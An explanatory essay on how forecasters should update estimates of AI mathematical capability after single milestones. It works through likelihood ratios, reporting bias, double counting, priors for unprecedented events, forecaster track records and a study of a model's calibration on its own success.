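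Suppose a forecaster thinks a system solves either 10% or 1% of open problems of some kind, and gives the 10% rate a 20% chance. (This and the worked examples below are illustrations.) The forecaster then learns that the system has solved at least one problem in a pool of 15. The chance of that is 79% at the higher rate (1 − 0.9¹⁵) and 14% at the lower rate (1 − 0.99¹⁵). The likelihood ratio is 5.7, so the odds of the 10% rate rise from 0.25 to 1.42, which raises its probability from 20% to 59%.

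| News | Chance at a 10% rate | Chance at a 1% rate | Likelihood ratio | New probability of the 10% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of 15 solved | 79% | 14% | 5.7 | 59% |
| Exactly one of 15 solved | 34% | 13% | 2.6 | 40% |
| At least one solved somewhere in 20 pools of 15 | Almost 100% | 95% | 1.05 | 21% |
| At least one of 700 solved | Almost 100% | 99.9% | 1.00 | 20% |

"Exactly one success" is weaker evidence than "at least one success" because it includes 14 failures. A success is ten times as likely at the higher rate, so it multiplies the odds in favor of that rate by 10. Each failure divides those odds by 1.1, so 14 failures reduce the combined factor to 2.6, and about 24 would cancel the success.

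The third row shows the effect of reporting bias. If only successful groups announce anything, the public hears the same news as in the first row, but it should barely change the forecast. A headline that AI has solved an open problem would be accurate in all four rows, yet it could justify raising a forecast from 20% to 59% or leaving it unchanged.

The likelihood ratio also depends on which success rates the forecaster compares. Exactly one success in 15 attempts favours a 10% rate over a 1% rate, but very slightly favours 5% over 10%. The result can therefore be decent evidence that a system isn't hopeless without being evidence that it is very good.

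### Failures and expected successes

A forecaster who would raise an estimate after a success has to lower it after a failure. If the system solves none of the 15 problems, the likelihood ratio is 0.24 and the probability of the 10% rate falls from 20% to 5.6%. Before the test, the forecaster should have put the chance of at least one success at 27%. Weighting the probability after at least one success (59%) and after none (5.6%) by the chance of each result gives 27% × 59% + 73% × 5.6%, or the original 20%. If a forecaster raises the estimate after every first success but dismisses every zero as "too early to tell", the estimate will drift upwards regardless of how AI performs.

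Suppose the forecaster had started at 90% instead. At least one success would then raise the probability to 98%, while no successes would cut it to 68%. When a milestone is expected, missing it is the more informative result. There is a simple limit on how informative an expected success can be. Since the chance of the evidence E under any hypothesis H is at most 1,

P(H given E) ≤ P(H)/P(E).

If a forecaster gave a milestone an 80% chance, reaching it can't multiply the probability of anything by more than 1.25.

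Experimental models from Google and OpenAI achieved gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by solving the same five of the six problems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by the US team coach Evan Chen to argue that this result added little new information about AI capabilities. The five solved problems were rated between 5 and 25, and Google's Gemini Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 on the US olympiad that spring. The sixth was rated 50, harder than anything an AI system had solved, so failing it ruled out only extremely rapid progress. The models did show new reliability by writing five proofs without a logical gap in a single submission.

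People who hadn't followed those earlier results had much more to learn. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, about AI winning IMO gold. They gave a 2.3% chance that it would happen as early as it did, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. That limits their update to a factor of 43 (1/0.023). A careful forecaster would already have made most of that update by July 2025, as the earlier results came in.

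### Counting the same evidence twice

The combined likelihood ratio for two successes is the ratio for the first multiplied by the ratio for the second *given the first*. In the running example, two unrelated problems that the forecaster picked beforehand contribute a factor of 10 each, or 100 together. But if the second solution follows from the first in a few lines, even a weak system that has solved the first problem will solve the second, so the second factor is 1 and the total stays at 10. If the two problems only share a technique, a strong system might solve the second 80% of the time after solving the first, and a weak one 50% of the time, so the second factor would be 1.6.

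Even when one model's successes are unrelated, each one moves the forecast less than the one before, because the forecaster already expects more successes after the first. The first success raises the probability of the 10% rate from 20% to 71%, the second raises it to 96%, and the third adds less than four percentage points.

Forecasters can easily count the same evidence twice, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, shows. Levent Alpöge wrote that his and Claude's method also settles the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which is a greater mathematical achievement but not a second, independent success. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge's timeline of the advances behind the proof begins with a result OpenAI announced on 6 October. A forecaster who made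 a large update on that result had therefore already counted part of the evidence from the November proof.

Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) and Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reported the same proof, so reading both shouldn't move a forecast twice as far as reading one. Williams's later report did add evidence by describing how independent mathematicians ran several Lean proof-checkers on the 17 million lines of code, which made it much more probable that the proof was correct.

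### Priors for events that have never happened

Bayes' rule requires a starting probability, but before the first success there are no past successes to base it on. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson (2021) developed a way to choose one for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person. Nobody had built it, so he treated each year of research as a failed trial.

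Laplace's rule gives absurd answers here. It implies that researchers starting in 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Counting months as trials instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99%, though nothing about the research has changed.

Davidson replaced the rule with a beta prior that has two adjustable parts. The first-trial probability, 1/N, is the chance of success in the first year. The number of "virtual successes", v, sets how firmly the forecaster holds that belief. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

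1/(N + n/v).

Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) gives an example with a first-trial probability of 1 in 100. After 100 failures, the estimate falls to 1 in 200 with one virtual success, but only to 1 in 110 with ten.

If the next trial succeeds, the formula becomes (v + 1)/(vN + n + 1). In Epoch's example, one forecaster's estimate doubles and the other's rises by a tenth, which returns both to about 1 in 100. The estimates match again because both forecasters initially predicted one success in about 100 trials, and that is what happened.

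The answer therefore depends mostly on the first-trial probability, which Davidson chose by looking at comparable achievements. For AGI he preferred values between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 a year. One of his four comparisons, based on AI Impacts' sample of mathematical conjectures, gave a rate of about 1 in 170 a year. He considered it the least informative of the four for AGI, but it looks like the natural one for AI solving a famous conjecture. Using that rate as the first-trial probability, with one virtual success and 70 failed years since 1956, gives 1 in 240 for 2026. The starting date hardly matters, since counting from 2023 gives 1 in 173.

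Both estimates were too low by a factor of more than 100, judging by the rate of around 60% a year that Binder measured after May 2026. The error came from the comparison with people, who were no longer doing most of the work by 2026. Davidson's method can partly correct for this by defining a trial as a fixed percentage increase in computing power or in the number of researchers. A year in which computing power grows quickly then contains many trials. Counting trials by researchers instead of years raised his central estimate for AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%. Counting them by computing power gave 15%, though for that figure he also gave half the weight to a later starting date.

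A first success can also show which definition of a trial works better. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to a rule based on calendar years, which predicts a 1% chance of success this year, and one based on computing power, which predicts 10%. The average forecast is 5.5%. If the success happens, the second rule's weight rises to 91%. The forecast for the following year is then at least 9.2%, even if neither rule changes its estimate. A forecaster who had considered only calendar years could not have shifted weight to the better rule.

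Professional forecasters use a looser version of this procedure. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains how he estimated when AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem. He noted that only one had been solved since the prizes began in 2000, and that the problems were about a century old on average. He then read the rules and found that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, recognises a solution only at least two years after publication. He therefore gave a probability of 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's panels of experts and superforecasters both had a median of about 20% for 2030. The biggest influence on Mayland's forecast was a statement in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google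 DeepMind, that a solution might be a year and a half away.

OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. Under the two-year rule, their solution can't count before late 2028, so Mayland's 2% for 2027 still looks right as an answer to the question. But it would have badly misled anyone who read it as a forecast of what AI could do.

### The case that single results mislead

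The best argument for caution comes from a former IMO silver medallist who had overreacted to a FrontierMath result. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25% on the original FrontierMath, whose problems have known answers. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, expected the model to "crush the IMO". *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, which the medallist wrote in March 2025, reports tests of a similar model, o3-mini, after it became available. By OpenAI's figures, o3-mini solved 32% of FrontierMath with the help of a Python tool. In the medallist's own tests, mostly on Hungarian high-school competition problems, it did somewhat worse than the medallist had in ninth grade. It never solved a puzzle about a jumping grasshopper that five Hungarian pupils in the eighth and ninth grades had solved.

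The post mostly blames the type of problem. FrontierMath asked for answers a computer could check, such as a whole number, and a model can often find a number without being able to prove it is right. OpenAI's reported score on the hardest tier was 28%, barely below the overall score, which suggests that the model was solving the problems that needed few ideas. The test conditions also mattered, since Epoch's own run of o3-mini scored only 11%. A model that was poor at proofs was about as likely to score 25% as one that was good at them, so by Bayes' rule the score was almost no evidence about a model's ability to write proofs.

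Four months later, experimental models from OpenAI and Google wrote the five IMO proofs. The post was right about the models it tested, but a reader who concluded that AI was years away from IMO-level proofs would have been proved wrong by the summer. Part of the explanation was available in March, when Glazer replied that OpenAI had let its model reason for far longer than the public could, and that the model often used the time to correct its own mistakes. The author added this to the post as an important qualification.

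Markets can overreact too. Mowshowitz reports that in the week of the Riemann proof, the price of a bet that somebody would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. (P versus NP asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.) That rise implies a likelihood ratio of at least 19. If the Riemann proof was the only reason for it, the limit given earlier means traders must have given such a proof at most a 10% chance beforehand. Mowshowitz calls the rise an overreaction, though he also thinks 5% was too low.

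### The case that forecasters move too little

The record since 2022 mostly supports the opposite complaint. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that year with 169 experts and superforecasters, and later compared their forecasts with the results on four AI questions.

| Result | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| IMO gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
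| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The experts did better on all four questions. Multiplying the ratios gives a likelihood ratio of about 65 in their favour, but this overstates the evidence because the results are not independent. Better language models explain all four, so the table is closer to one large surprise than to four. Over all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate.

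Forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They overestimated the capture of carbon dioxide from the air by a factor of 30 or more. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a formula that extended current trends. That formula could help correct underestimates of AI progress, but not on a benchmark where every system scores zero, because there is no trend to extend.

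Public bets made in advance show how much evidence people thought a milestone would provide. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records a bet on whether AI would win IMO gold by 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning about AI risk, gave it at least 16%, and his opponent gave it 8%. A success would favor Yudkowsky's view by a likelihood ratio of 2, while a failure would favor his opponent's by only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1.

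Yudkowsky's opponent also wrote that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI (AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did) by 2040 from 25% to 40%. That is another likelihood ratio of 2, quite modest for an event he thought had an 8% chance. To be consistent, he should have planned to lower his probability to about 23.7% if there was no gold medal. Yudkowsky won the bet. One commenter had argued beforehand that if he did, observers should trust him only about 5% more, rather than twice as much, because neither man had spent much time on the question. The objection is fair, since the bet tested two quick guesses about olympiad problems and only indirectly tested the theories behind them.

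Forecasts of AI's wider effects have changed slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on panellists who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale in the summer of 2025 and again in spring 2026. Experts raised their ratings by 0.20 levels and superforecasters by 0.39. Small changes can be reasonable, since people who already expected rapid progress had little to revise. It is more worrying that both groups expected METR's time horizon at 80% reliability to reach only about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed in May.

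The largest miss was on the Riemann hypothesis. According to Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, the central estimate on Metaculus was 2035 only days before the announcement, and Terence Tao had suggested 2050 a month earlier. Mowshowitz cautions that many Metaculus users don't keep their forecasts current, so the real consensus was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, but still far from 2026.

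This success is also much harder to dismiss as a product of selection, because the problem was named in advance. Yudkowsky points out that for decades people had named the Riemann hypothesis as the result that would signal dangerously advanced AI. They had named a few other problems too, including P versus NP, but having so few candidates barely weakens the evidence. In the running example, solving at least one of six named problems still has a likelihood ratio of 8.

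A sceptic can reply that the problem was simply easier than people thought. Häggström calls this suggestion "mostly cope", but it has a sound core. An early solution is evidence about both the system's ability and the problem's difficulty, and the surprise should be divided between them. If the forecaster's uncertainty about each follows a bell curve, the share that goes to ability is

σ_A²/(σ_A² + σ_D²/n),

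where σ_A and σ_D are the standard deviations for ability and difficulty, and n is the number of unrelated problems solved. Suppose the forecaster is three times as uncertain about a problem's difficulty as about AI's ability. After one solution, only 10% of the surprise is about ability. After ten, 53% is, because ten unrelated problems are unlikely all to be easier than they looked. This is a good reason to have moved cautiously after the hypergraph solution in March. By November it was a poor reason for anyone to keep forecasts where they were.

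On AI mathematics, the people who say forecasts move too little after a milestone have the better record. Their opponents' advice still holds for the narrower task of judging what a particular model can do from a single score.

### A model's forecasts of its own success

A model's own predictions might also help forecasters judge which problems it will solve next. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026). On 12 August 2026, the model listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving, with a probability for each. Half were lesser-known and half were moderately well known. The model then worked on them until 1 September.

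Khaitan and colleagues excluded eight problems that were no longer open when the model made its forecasts and five with faulty or unclear statements. The model's mean forecast for the remaining 87 was 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions. It solved nine, or 10.3% (95% interval 5.5% to 18.5%).

| Model's forecast | Problems | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 | 5% |
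| 70–79% | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 | 0% |

One way to score such forecasts is the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, so lower is better. The model scored 0.351. A constant forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, and a constant 10% about 0.09.

The model was better at ranking problems. Its AUROC was 0.714, meaning a randomly chosen solved problem had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5. It solved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more (24%), and five of the other 70 (7%).

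Nine successes are too few to be sure of even this. If the forecasts were worthless, the top 17 would still include at least four of the nine successes about 7% of the time. The nine also represent only about six separate achievements, because one argument settled two problems about magnetic fields and another settled three about a type of surface. When Khaitan and colleagues allowed for related problems, on a slightly larger set of 92 problems, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.407 to 0.906, which includes the 0.5 expected from guessing. They also didn't record how much effort went into each problem. If the model worked harder on the problems it ranked highest, the forecasts would look better than they were.

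The model solved eight of the 46 lesser-known problems in the set of 92 and one of the 46 better-known ones. Simply ranking every lesser-known problem above every better-known one gives an AUROC of 0.72, the same as the model's own forecasts on that set. As with the OEIS conjectures, how little attention a problem has received may predict success as well as any self-report from the model.

A forecaster can still use the model's ratings as evidence, though not as probabilities. Four of the nine solved problems had a rating of at least 75%, compared with 13 of the 78 unsolved ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.7. If that ratio holds in a pool where the usual solve rate is 3%, a high rating would raise a problem's chance of being solved to about 7.5%. That is useful for deciding where to spend a computing budget, but any single highly rated problem will probably remain unsolved.

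The most common mistake was treating a promising first step as a proof. For example, the model rated one conjecture about a surface called the critical hyperbolic catenoid at 85%, but it reduced the conjecture to two conditions on the signs of certain quantities and got no further.

Models can also be underconfident. When asked for the chance that the Riemann hypothesis would be proved within 40 days, Claude said 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Mowshowitz thinks Claude's biggest error was not considering that someone might be asking because a proof already existed.

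### What to find out before updating

Before changing a forecast, it helps to write down the probability one would have given the milestone the day before. If that probability was high, the milestone adds little information. The next step is to find out how many problems the system tried, who chose them and when, and whether other groups tried and failed without reporting it. These facts can lower the likelihood ratio in the running example from 5.7 to about 1.

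The number of attempts matters nearly as much. If the 10% and 1% chances apply to each attempt, and the system makes ten independent attempts at each of the 15 problems, the ratio for at least one success is only 1.3. Errors in checking also lower the ratio. If the check accepts 1% of wrong answers, the ratio for a single attempt at each problem falls from 5.7 to 3.2. To judge progress rather than ability, a forecaster also needs the older models' results under the same conditions. If the new solution uses an idea from an earlier one, the forecaster may already have made most of the update when the earlier one appeared.

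After exactly one success in 15, the forecaster in the example gives the 10% solve rate a 40% chance and the 1% rate a 60% chance. The system will therefore most likely solve either about ten or about one of the next 100 problems. The forecaster should report both possibilities, because a single forecast based on the average rate of 4.6% would be four or five solutions, and the chance of exactly four or five is only about 3%.

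Someone deciding on a safety precaution may care almost entirely about the higher rate. Suppose the 15 problems test a dangerous skill, and failing to take a precaution against a system with the 10% rate would cost 50 times as much as the precaution. The precaution is worthwhile whenever the probability of that rate is above 2%. That probability is 40% after one success and still 5.6% after none, so the precaution is worthwhile either way, and waiting for a first success would be a mistake. Starting from 20%, the probability would fall below 2% only after 27 failures in a row, so 15 problems are too few to justify going without the precaution.
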